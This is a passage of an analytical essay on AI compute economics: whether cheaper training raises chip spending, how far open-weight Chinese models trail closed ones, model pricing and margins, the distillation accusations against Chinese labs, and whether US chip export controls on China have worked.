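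### When lower costs raise spending

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found so many new uses for the cheaper power. This is now known as the Jevons paradox. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, applied it to AI in a post on X in January 2025. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) used the term to explain why total spending was climbing even though the cost of computing was "plummeting".

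The paradox occurs only if people respond strongly enough to the lower cost. Suppose a company runs 1 million tasks a month, each using one GPU-hour at a cost of $2. A better method then halves the GPU time per task.

| Tasks per month after the change | GPU-hours | Monthly spending |
|---|---|---|
| Before: 1 million | 1 million | $2 million |
| 1.5 million | 0.75 million | $1.5 million |
| 2 million | 1 million | $2 million |
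| 3 million | 1.5 million | $3 million |

Spending rises only if the number of tasks more than doubles. Economists measure the response with a number called elasticity:

new spending ÷ old spending = (old unit cost ÷ new unit cost)^(elasticity − 1)

A fall in cost raises spending if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1. The three outcomes in the table correspond to elasticities of about 0.58, 1 and 1.58.

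Training V3 took an eleventh as many GPU-hours as training Llama 3.1 405B. If every developer made the same saving, they would have to do more than 11 times as much training before they needed more chips for it. A company that wanted one model as good as Llama would buy fewer chips, so the argument depends on whether companies want more than that.

### Savings spent on stronger models

Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that large computing budgets give developers an advantage. He started from scaling laws, the finding that models improve steadily as developers spend more on training them. In his example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A method that makes training twice as efficient would let a developer reach 40% for $5 million.

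The developer could keep the other $5 million, but Amodei expects it to spend the full $10 million and get a better model. That model would solve about 46% of the tasks if the pattern in his example holds between the points he gives. He thinks a more intelligent system is so valuable that companies put all the savings into training, "limited only by the company's financial resources".

This differs from the coal example, because the company buys a better product instead of more of the same one. Taken literally, it also implies only that spending stays the same. For spending to rise, the company has to earn more revenue from the better model or use it to raise more money from investors. Amodei believed this would happen, and called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". He predicted that several American companies would have millions of chips, costing tens of billions of dollars, in 2026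 or 2027. He had an interest in the prediction, because he ran a company that needed investors to pay for such chips.

### Chip sales and capital expenditure since January 2025

Nvidia's revenue was $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, the day before its shares fell. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it was $115.8 billion, nearly three times as much, and $107.6 billion of that came from data-centre products. The company expected about $130 billion for the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). While revenue roughly doubled from $57.0 billion a year earlier, Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, rose from 73.4% to 74.8%.

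Nvidia's largest customers also increased their budgets. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks capital expenditure at Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. That was also 84% of their spending in all of 2024, which must have been about $250 billion. For 2025, the Chinese news service 财联社 gives a total of $455.8 billion, though it may count some items differently. Three of the four companies raised their own 2026 forecasts during the year, and Microsoft's October figure is well above Fitzgerald's January estimate.

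| Company | Expected 2026 spending, as of January | As of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft lowered its July figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Chips account for only part of this spending. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking, and the rest to data centres.

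AI developers' own spending is a closer test of Amodei's argument. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, as Josh You of Epoch AI found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling every year. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, based on the electric power the company says its data centres have. Amodei's forecast of the scale was therefore about right.

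The prediction that cheap training would soon reduce chip sales was wrong. Meta, for example, expects efficiency and spending to rise together. It told investors that its AI system, Muse, takes a lot of computing to run, and that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. In the same quarter, it raised the lower end of its spending forecast by $5 billion.

### Why growth does not prove the paradox

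The Jevons paradox, applied to chips, is the claim that efficiency gains cause people to use more chips than they otherwise would. Growth in chip sales doesn't prove this, because nobody can observe how many chips people would have used without the gains. Sales could have grown for other reasons, and they might have grown even faster without them.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the arithmetic capacity of the chips grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much work by agents. If customers used all of this capacity, the effect on chip demand depends on how much work they would have wanted at the old cost. If they would have wanted 4.6 times as much, companies would have needed 4.6 times the chip capacity without the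 improvement, so efficiency reduced demand for chips by 43%. If they would have wanted only twice as much, efficiency raised the growth in chip demand from twofold to 2.6-fold. Only the second case is a Jevons paradox, but chip sales would be the same in both.

Higher spending can also reflect higher prices. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, including $5 billion on short-term computing commitments, which cost much more than the same computing under multi-year contracts, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*. Its spending therefore grew faster than the amount of computing it received. H100 rental prices also rose in 2026, which suggests that demand was growing faster than supply.

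AI products have changed too. Reasoning models and agents write far more tokens per task than the chatbots of 2024, and customers might have wanted them even if the cost per token had not fallen. Epoch AI finds that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Nvidia's total sales therefore depend heavily on uses that have little to do with the cost of training a leading model.

Some of the spending is for demand that has not yet arrived. Over the 12 months to September 2026, the four companies' free cash flow (the cash left after capital expenditure) was $62 billion, down 70% from a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected in June that capital expenditure at these four companies and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in that quarter. If customers eventually pay for less computing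 than the companies have built, chip orders could fall for reasons unrelated to efficiency.

The best evidence for the paradox would come from how users respond to lower prices when other conditions stay the same. The sales figures disprove the prediction of a slump and are consistent with Amodei's explanation, but they cannot confirm it.

### What followers can save

The argument that large computing budgets don't protect leading AI companies from competitors is strongest when it is based on research spending rather than the cost of the final training run. Final runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. If a leader spends $10 million on final runs and $90 million on experiments and other research, a follower that can skip two thirds of that $90 million in research spends $40 million in total. Making its final runs twice as efficient would save it only another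 $5 million.

Denain and Wu list several ways developers can skip research. Ideas spread through publications and rumours. Competitors can study how a leading model behaves and work out how its developer built it, or they can train on its outputs. Even knowing that something is possible helps, because a team can then concentrate on it. DeepSeek has made it easier for others to skip research by publishing its methods in unusual detail.

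If followers skip experiments, final runs should make up a larger share of their research compute. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's 9.6%. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide error margins. The test is also indirect, because a follower could save on some experiments and spend the money on others, which would leave its share unchanged.

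The companies' absolute budgets are better evidence. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent only 3 to 4% as much as OpenAI on research compute, yet both released competitive models. They did not need a large budget to do so, though others may have needed one to make the discoveries that MiniMax and Z.ai used.

Computing budgets don't determine how the leading AI companies rank against each other either. Epoch AI judges that Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025", yet by September 2026 Anthropic had the higher revenue. But Anthropic has since had to buy computing on a scale that few companies could afford.

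### The distillation accusations

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is the most controversial way to save on research. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of service forbid. In his essay, Amodei took no position on such reports and accepted DeepSeek's description of its training.

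A year later, in February 2026, Anthropic made more detailed accusations. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. It counted more than 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, about 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. Denain and Wu cite the MiniMax figure.

DeepSeek denied part of the earlier accusation when Nature reviewed the R1 paper, telling the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model's training data came from the web and could include text that other AI models had written. The denial came before Anthropic's accusations and doesn't address them.

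Critics replied that American developers had done the same thing themselves by training their models on other people's writing without permission. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The critics have a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't affect whether the accusations are true. A more serious problem is that Anthropic, which competes with all three companies, identified the accounts itself, so outsiders have to rely on its word for who was behind them.

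The benefits probably also differed greatly. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on about 1.5 million examples. If each exchange with Claude yielded one usable example, MiniMax would have collected about 13 million, almost nine times as many, and DeepSeek 150,000, a tenth as many. MiniMax's examples could make a real difference to post-training if they were good. DeepSeek's would be a minor contribution unless the company chose them very carefully, although the s1 team got useful results from only 1,000.

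Even MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would be a tiny amount of data for pre-training. At 2,000 tokens each, they would contain 26 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the amount DeepSeek used for V3. Distillation can save a follower much of the work of teaching a model to reason or use tools, but the follower still needs a pre-trained base model.

It is also hard to detect from a finished model. Denain and Wu mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but they give this little weight because a model could learn this from AI-written text on the web.

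### How far open models trail

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, so anyone can download and run them, while leading American companies mostly keep theirs private. The time these "open-weight" models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long a large computing budget keeps a developer ahead.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated this lag using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each open model, he counted back from the day its weights came out to the day a closed model with at least the same score became available.

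| Open model | Developer | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. On 3 December 2026 it was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, and 177 days for Ergo, the best American open model. Three months is a short time to earn back billions of dollars, so these results support the view that large computing budgets give only weak protection from competitors.

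These lags don't show that DeepSeek started a steady catch-up. Meta's Llama was only 71 days behind in July 2024, five months before V3. R1's lag was almost twice as long, because Raschka's method matches it with a model from September 2024, the month OpenAI released o1-preview.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same figure from a Mozilla study. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The difference suggests that open models do better on tests their developers can prepare for. The analysis also found that the gap had been smallest around R1's release, which contradicts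 Raschka's series.

A lag measured in days can also understate a large difference in ability. On Raschka's index, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 and Ergo had 323. The 14 points between the two open models correspond to 84 days, while the 31 points between Kimi and Claude correspond to only 93, because the leader had recently improved much faster than before. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer.

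Still, the leaders' much larger budgets have not produced a steadily widening gap. Lambert had expected one and said in 2026 that he was surprised. He thinks closed models are more reliable and more useful in general than open ones with similar scores. If he is right, the scores again make the lag look shorter than it is.

### What users pay

Low prices are the other argument against the idea that large computing budgets protect leading labs from competitors. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Only Opus 5.5 scored higher in one Artificial Analysis ranking at the time. Customers who can get nearly the same quality for half the price have little reason to pay more for a model from a lab with a larger computing budget.

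OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, however, cost the same as Kimi. Closed developers can also cut prices, as OpenAI's plans for GPT-5.6 Luna showed. The claim that Chinese models are far cheaper fits DeepSeek V4, at $0.87 per million output tokens, much better than it fits Moonshot's best model. If the leading developers have to lower their prices to keep customers, their competitive advantage is weak even if the customers stay.

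Low prices can also mean thin profits rather than low costs. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated several developers' annualised revenue (recent monthly revenue multiplied by 12) and gross margins. The revenue figures in the table come from China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026), and the margins come from Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

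| Company | Annualised revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 65% |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | Not given |
| ByteDance | $4 billion | Not given |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | Not given |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Moonshot | $1 billion | Not given |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | 18% |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion | 45% |

The six Chinese companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of access to their models, so their AI businesses as a whole are larger. Bianews says the low prices of Chinese services are an important reason for the thin margins. Gross margins exclude research costs, so a company with a positive gross margin can still make a loss. MiniMax, for example, had an adjusted loss of $186 million on revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of 2025.

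DeepSeek is a partial exception. Epoch AI estimates its gross margin on selling access to V4 at 70 to 80%, according to 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. That is far above the company's overall margin of 45%, which suggests that DeepSeek's low prices come from efficient serving. Epoch AI also estimates DeepSeek's annualised revenue at about $1 billion, twice Rhodium's estimate, so all these numbers are rough.

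### Serving users takes a fleet

The best argument that large computing budgets are still an advantage is that a company needs chips to earn money from a model, however little it spent on training. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it launched Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. A developer with more chips could have kept accepting subscribers.

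A developer can get around this shortage by publishing its model's weights, which lets other companies run the model on their own chips. Krywko suggests that this can turn other companies' computing power into an advantage for the developer. But those companies also take most of the revenue. 张 cites Epoch AI's estimate that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

Z.ai lost customers especially quickly. On 26 August 2026 it published the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash and offered the model at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers choose between companies that run the same model. Twelve competitors were offering it a day later and 26 by 15 September, eight of them at lower prices than Z.ai. The model's total use grew by 17% in 20 days, but Z.ai's share of it fell from 88% to 22%, so the company was processing about 70% fewer tokens a day.

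Moonshot has tried to avoid this through its licence for K3, which requires any company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot is reportedly seeking up to 30% of the revenue from K3 on the American cloud services. It is unclear whether courts would enforce such terms, because the law on who owns model weights is unsettled.

This revenue matters for the next model. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert writes that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. He also thinks closed developers could pull clearly ahead in one area, possibly by using reinforcement learning on user feedback. A company needs many users for that, and enough chips to serve them.

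American companies have far more chips. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's AI investment at 15 to 20% of the American level, with about $139 billion expected in 2026. US limits on chip sales make it harder for Chinese developers to close this gap, even when they have the money.

A large computing budget is also a risk for the leaders. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic returned to an operating loss, on revenue of $17 billion. Its compute and infrastructure costs rose from 48% of revenue to 58% in one quarter. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company has also committed to $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic's computing protects it only while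 customers pay more for the best model, and if open models forced prices down sharply, it would still owe that money.

### Why a cheap final run fits both views

Amodei's example can also show how a cheaper training method narrows the gap between a leader and a follower only until the leader adopts it. A leader that spends $100 million on training has a model that solves 60% of the coding tasks, and a follower that spends $10 million has one that solves 40%. If only the follower discovers a method that doubles efficiency, its model improves to about 46% and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. Once the leader adopts the method too, its model reaches about 66% and the gap returns to 20 points. Both companies still spend as much on chips as before.

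The follower still benefits, because some customers only need a model that can solve 45% of the tasks, and they no longer have to buy it from the leader when the follower is cheaper. Customers who need 65% previously had no suitable model to buy, and now only the leader sells one. The leader's position is therefore weaker in routine work, even though the same saving strengthens it in the most difficult work.

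In this example, the follower might spend V3's $5.576 million to match an older model, while the leader might use the same methods in a run costing a hundred times more. The value of the leader's advantage depends on how many customers need the best model and what they will pay for it. Lambert expects open models to gain a growing share of repetitive automation tasks, where a cheaper model is often good enough.

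## Claims about whether export controls work

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had made to comply with American export controls, so people used the $5.576 million figure to argue about those controls. Some concluded that the controls had failed, because a leading model seemed to need few chips. Others thought the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese developers to become efficient. Defenders replied that the controls take years to have an effect, and that V3 was trained on chips that China could still buy legally in 2023.

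### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules. These are the ones that matter most here:

| Date | Change | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on chips' arithmetic speed and connection speed | Nvidia can no longer sell the A100 or H100 to China and offers the A800 and H800 instead |
| October 2023 | Stricter limits | China loses the A800 and H800, but the H20 stays legal |
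| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Nvidia expects to lose $5.5 billion |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 and weaker chips | Large legal sales become possible again |
| November 2026 | Licence requirement for data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies | Chinese developers may lose chips they use abroad |

Gregory Allen's March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, describes a flaw in the 2022 rule that made V3's cluster possible. A chip that stayed within just one of the rule's two limits remained legal. Officials expected Nvidia to need years to design such a chip, leaving Chinese customers with the V100, a 2017 model, in the meantime.

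The US government did not know at first that Nvidia could slow down finished chips by blowing tiny fuses on them. Nvidia turned A100s into A800s this way, which slowed their connections but not their arithmetic. The H800 needed only a minor redesign. Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not close the loophole until October 2023.

The US began requiring a licence for the H20 on 15 April 2025, according to Tech Policy Press's *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip of the same generation as the H100 with more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect. Officials used to refuse licences for such chips by default but now judge each application separately.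 The chips have to pass through an American laboratory for testing, which would presumably incur a 25% import tariff, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits.

These rules mainly dealt with where a chip goes. The H200 rule does forbid buyers from giving military or security users remote access, but Chinese companies could still rent more advanced chips in data centres abroad. BIS (2026) announced a remote-access rule in November to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires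 licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers.

### What a run on 2,048 chips can show

Chinese state media presented DeepSeek as proof that "breaking through U.S. tech restrictions is not impossible", in the words of one outlet that Allen quotes. Many commentators in China and the United States concluded that the controls had failed. They reasoned that no practical limit on chip sales can stop a company that can train a leading model on 2,048 second-rate chips for less than $6 million.

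This is right about V3's final run, because no export rule could reliably keep so few chips out of a country as large as China. The servers in V3's cluster would cost at most about $82 million at 2026 prices. According to an April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on China, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates in March 2026 with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. That amount would buy at least 30 clusters like V3's at the same prices.

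Amodei expects the most advanced AI to need millions of chips, and he considers well-enforced export controls the only way to stop China from getting that many. He doubts that anyone designed the controls to keep "a few tens of thousands of chips" from China. He thinks smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but would struggle to hide ten billion, let alone a hundred billion.

When CSIS published its report, the world's largest AI cluster, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 H100s. It could provide as many GPU-hours in 14 hours as V3's final run used in two months. A run that small cannot show what a developer could do with 100 times as many chips, or how much a developer loses by not having them.

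Whether the controls had failed by January 2025 depends on their aim. If they were meant to prevent any Chinese company from coming close to the leaders, the quality of V3 and R1 shows that they had failed. That conclusion doesn't depend on cost, because the controls would have failed just as badly if V3's final run had cost $100 million on the same legal type of chip. If they were meant to keep China's total computing power well below America's, the relevant evidence is the size of the two countries' chip fleets, which the $5.576 million figure doesn't measure.

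Nvidia responded by calling DeepSeek's advances "fully export control compliant", as Amodei notes. This statement addressed the suspicion that someone had sold DeepSeek banned chips, and it is consistent with training on H800s. It does not establish whether DeepSeek also had smuggled H100s, because Nvidia does not control where its customers resell their servers. Nvidia also has a strong commercial interest in looser rules. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said "we don't have to worry" about the Chinese military using American chips, a remark that the House Select Committee on China (2026) criticised in a letter to the Commerce Department.

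### Whether scarcity caused the efficiency

The law professor Angela Zhang argues that China's gains in efficiency are "a direct response to the escalating export restrictions", and that the United States inadvertently spurred Chinese innovation. New York University's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying* reports that Julia Stoyanovich, who directs a centre for responsible AI there, told members of the House science committee she doubted that a technological cold war benefits anyone, because people "figure out a way to do things differently, cheaper, and better".

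DeepSeek-V3's low cost is not enough to show that export controls caused developers to become more efficient. Better evidence would be design choices that make sense only on restricted chips, restricted developers improving faster than unrestricted ones, or a developer's efficiency gains slowing once it obtained more chips.

Some of V3's design choices do fit the claim that export controls pushed DeepSeek to train more efficiently. DeepSeek limited how many servers each token could go to and set aside part of each chip for communication because the H800's connections are slow. With faster connections, it would have had less reason to do either. But these measures mainly compensated for the slow connections. Nvidia's benchmark of V3 on H100s ran slightly slower than DeepSeek's own training on H800s, so the extra engineering brought the H800 to about the level of the unrestricted H100. It cannot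 explain why V3 took an eleventh of the GPU-hours of Llama 3.1 405B.

That saving came mostly from V3's sparse design, which creates the kind of traffic between chips that the H800 handles badly. A team designing around slow connections would have had a reason to avoid that design. A shortage of chips could still have pushed DeepSeek towards a sparse model, which needs less arithmetic. But DeepSeek trained V3 on only 2,048 chips, and if SemiAnalysis's estimate is right, it had access to several times as many H800s.

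The comparison with unrestricted developers also gives Zhang's case little support. American companies had been cutting the cost of reaching a given level of ability for years, and V3 was probably close to that trend. Allen adds that High-Flyer was already obsessed with computing efficiency before the first controls, because trading firms compete on speed, though its work focused more on fast responses than on cheap training.

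Evidence from 2026 is mixed. DeepSeek's V4 uses 3% of its parameters for each token, compared with V3's 5.5%, even though DeepSeek may have had better chips by the time it built V4. This suggests DeepSeek would pursue sparse designs with or without a chip shortage. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 supports Zhang's argument better. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November 2026 while its much larger flagship was behind schedule, and says a new design lets the 750-billion-parameter model match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. But nobody has shown that Z.ai developed the design because of the delay.

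The House committee takes a middle position in its April 2026 report, writing that China's constraints have not stopped its progress on models but "have shaped it". The committee says DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot chose lightweight models that need little computing. "Lightweight" is a poor description of the largest models of 2026. DeepSeek's V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has nearly twice as many, although both are sparse. The committee cites a Chinese government plan for small models in factories for this claim, which is weak evidence about why these three companies designed their models as they did.

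Even if scarcity caused some of the efficiency, the controls backfired only if China ended up better off than it would have been with more chips. DeepSeek could have used the same methods on a larger cluster to train a stronger model. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser at CSIS, said that with more computing power "God knows how capable they would be". Anyone claiming that the controls backfired would have to argue that DeepSeek would never have found these methods with plenty of chips, and that the methods were worth more than the chips it lost.

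Allen also objects that American companies can apply DeepSeek's published methods to much larger fleets of chips, and that each chip China didn't get went to a customer elsewhere, usually in the United States, because Nvidia could sell every chip it made. The second objection concerns the two countries' relative position and holds only while chips are scarce. The House committee makes the same argument against selling China the H200, which uses the same scarce memory and packaging capacity as chips for American customers.

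Liang Wenfeng, who is well placed to know, describes the controls as a hindrance. In July 2024, five months before V3, he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He has also said that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Allen interprets this as the effect of using H800s instead of H100s, but V3's training speed shows no such slowdown after DeepSeek's optimizations. Liang may have been describing the situation before that work, or a wider gap between Chinese and American developers. His complaint about the number of chips is more plausible, though as a buyer he had an interest in seeing the bans lifted.

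### Whether the controls work with a delay

Allen attributes DeepSeek's success largely to the flaw in the 2022 rule. The H800 remained legal to sell to China for a year, and Nvidia's sales there exceeded $9 billion from the end of October 2022 to the end of October 2023. That total includes products with little use in AI, but V3's cluster would have cost less than 1% of it. Chips bought before the ban remained usable afterward. DeepSeek trained V3 about a year after the ban, well within the four years over which owners commonly spread the cost of a server.

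Amodei similarly argues that the mix of chips SemiAnalysis described shows the controls are working, because without them DeepSeek would have bought only H100s. He assumes the H800s were shipped before the ban and notes that the H20s were still legal in January 2025, so any H100s DeepSeek had are the only chips that must have been smuggled. His argument relies on an estimate of the fleet that outsiders cannot check, and DeepSeek hasn't said when it bought the H800s.

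V3's design is better evidence that DeepSeek used H800s. Allen cites the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who pointed out that many of V3's methods are ideal for chips with slow connections. DeepSeek would have had little reason to put so much work into overcoming a limitation its chips did not have. V3 therefore probably ran on H800s, but DeepSeek could still have had other chips elsewhere in the company. It would have had a reason to hide any H100s, since possessing them would imply a violation of American law.

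Smuggling patterns also suggest that the 2023 ban had an effect. There was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling while buyers could legally get the A800 and H800, according to reporting by The Information that Allen cites. By early 2024, he writes, large H100 smuggling operations were under way. The same evidence shows that enforcement had gaps. Journalists interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of more than $100 million in sales.

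Amodei and Allen disagree about how much the controls had hurt DeepSeek by early 2025. Amodei says the company was not "substantially more resource-constrained" than American developers. Allen believes the controls were already a serious problem and cites Liang's complaint. If Amodei is right, we can learn little from V3 about how a developer copes with tight controls, because DeepSeek had not yet had to. V3 is a better test if Allen is right, and in that case DeepSeek coped well.

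If the controls work with a delay, Chinese developers should fall further behind as their legally bought chips age. Allen expected the largest effects to come when American companies moved to clusters 10 or 100 times bigger. So far the gap has not widened. An unnamed American AI executive told the House committee in early 2025 that China was only three months behind. DeepSeek said in April 2026 that its V4 model was three to six months behind the best models. Raschka calculated that the best Chinese open model was still about three months behind in December 2026.

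This counts against the stronger forecasts, but it is not a clean test of them, because Chinese developers have had at least four ways to use chips newer than the ones they bought in 2023.

| Route | Reported example | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Buying with a licence | Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, H200s | Possible since January 2026 |
| Renting abroad | ByteDance, about 36,000 B200s (a Blackwell chip) in Malaysia | Largely unrestricted until November 2026 |
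| Buying through a foreign subsidiary | Chinese companies with operations in Malaysia | BIS says this has needed a licence since 2023 |
| Smuggling | The $2.5 billion Super Micro case | Illegal |

The examples of licensed purchases, renting and smuggling come from the House committee's April 2026 report, which says more than 400,000 H200s could reach China's leading AI companies. Quartz reported at the end of May 2026 that BIS had issued guidance on foreign subsidiaries after questions about whether Chinese companies had used them to obtain Blackwell chips without a licence.

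Because of these exceptions, supporters of the controls can attribute every strong Chinese model to a loophole, and opponents can treat every loophole as proof that controls cannot work. The delay argument is testable only if its supporters say in advance how far China should fall behind once a particular loophole closes.

Allen himself says controls can "at best slow and disrupt" China's efforts, and only if the United States prevents large-scale smuggling and Huawei fails to supply a good alternative. He quotes Gerard DiPippo of the research institute RAND, who expects the Chinese government to keep supporting companies like DeepSeek even if the economy is weak, and who warns Western policymakers not to be surprised when China continues to catch up.

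### The figure in official documents

Allen quoted the $5.576 million figure in written testimony for the House science committee's hearing "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive" on 8 April 2025. Allen included the number of GPU-hours and the assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, and warned that it is unfair to compare DeepSeek's $5 million with the hundreds of millions that American companies need. Allen made a small error in saying that the figure leaves out post-training, because DeepSeek's table includes $10,000 for it.

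Eight days later the House Select Committee on China published the report *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The summary in the committee's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) does not mention the $5.576 million figure. It emphasises the number of chips instead, stating that DeepSeek reportedly used more than 60,000 and "may have" obtained them by getting around the controls.

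The total matches SemiAnalysis's estimate, in which only the 10,000 H100s were a model that Nvidia could never legally sell to China. The other five sixths were A100s, H800s and H20s, which had all been legal to sell there at some point. The summary also counts all the company's chips as used for its AI, though High-Flyer used some of them for trading. It therefore overstates the resources behind DeepSeek's AI, while those who took $5.576 million for the whole cost of V3 understated them. The committee recommended wider export controls and a ban on federal purchases of Chinese AI models, according to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses 'Profound' Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025).

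The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, did use V3's training figure in a letter of 28 January 2026 to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently, and quoted an internal Nvidia document stating that V3 "requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". He concluded that Nvidia's support had undermined the controls by letting DeepSeek get near-leading performance from H800s. Nellis (2026) reported on the letter the same day in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*.

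The quoted words are almost identical to the abstract of DeepSeek's report, so the document shows neither that Nvidia measured anything nor how much its help contributed. The letter also repeats the phrase "full training" without explaining that the hours exclude experiments, and compares those hours with what American developers "typically require". Moolenaar acknowledges that DeepSeek was not on any American blacklist when Nvidia helped it, and that Nvidia treated it as an ordinary customer.

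He wanted strict enforcement of the H200 rule, even if that prevented all H200 sales to China. Those who say the controls failed use the same GPU-hour figure to argue that limiting chips is pointless. The figure supports neither policy by itself. It shows that DeepSeek used its chips well, which could mean that extra chips would make little difference to the company or that they would be especially valuable to it.

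### The chips behind DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3

Before DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, some people expected it to show that China no longer needed American chips for training. ChinaTalk concluded that DeepSeek had still trained the model on Nvidia hardware. Sources told the Chinese news site 36Kr that V4 was late partly because DeepSeek had been moving its training software from Nvidia to Huawei chips. ChinaTalk thinks the pressure to prove that Chinese chips work probably led to a failed training run in mid-2025 and delayed V4 by months.

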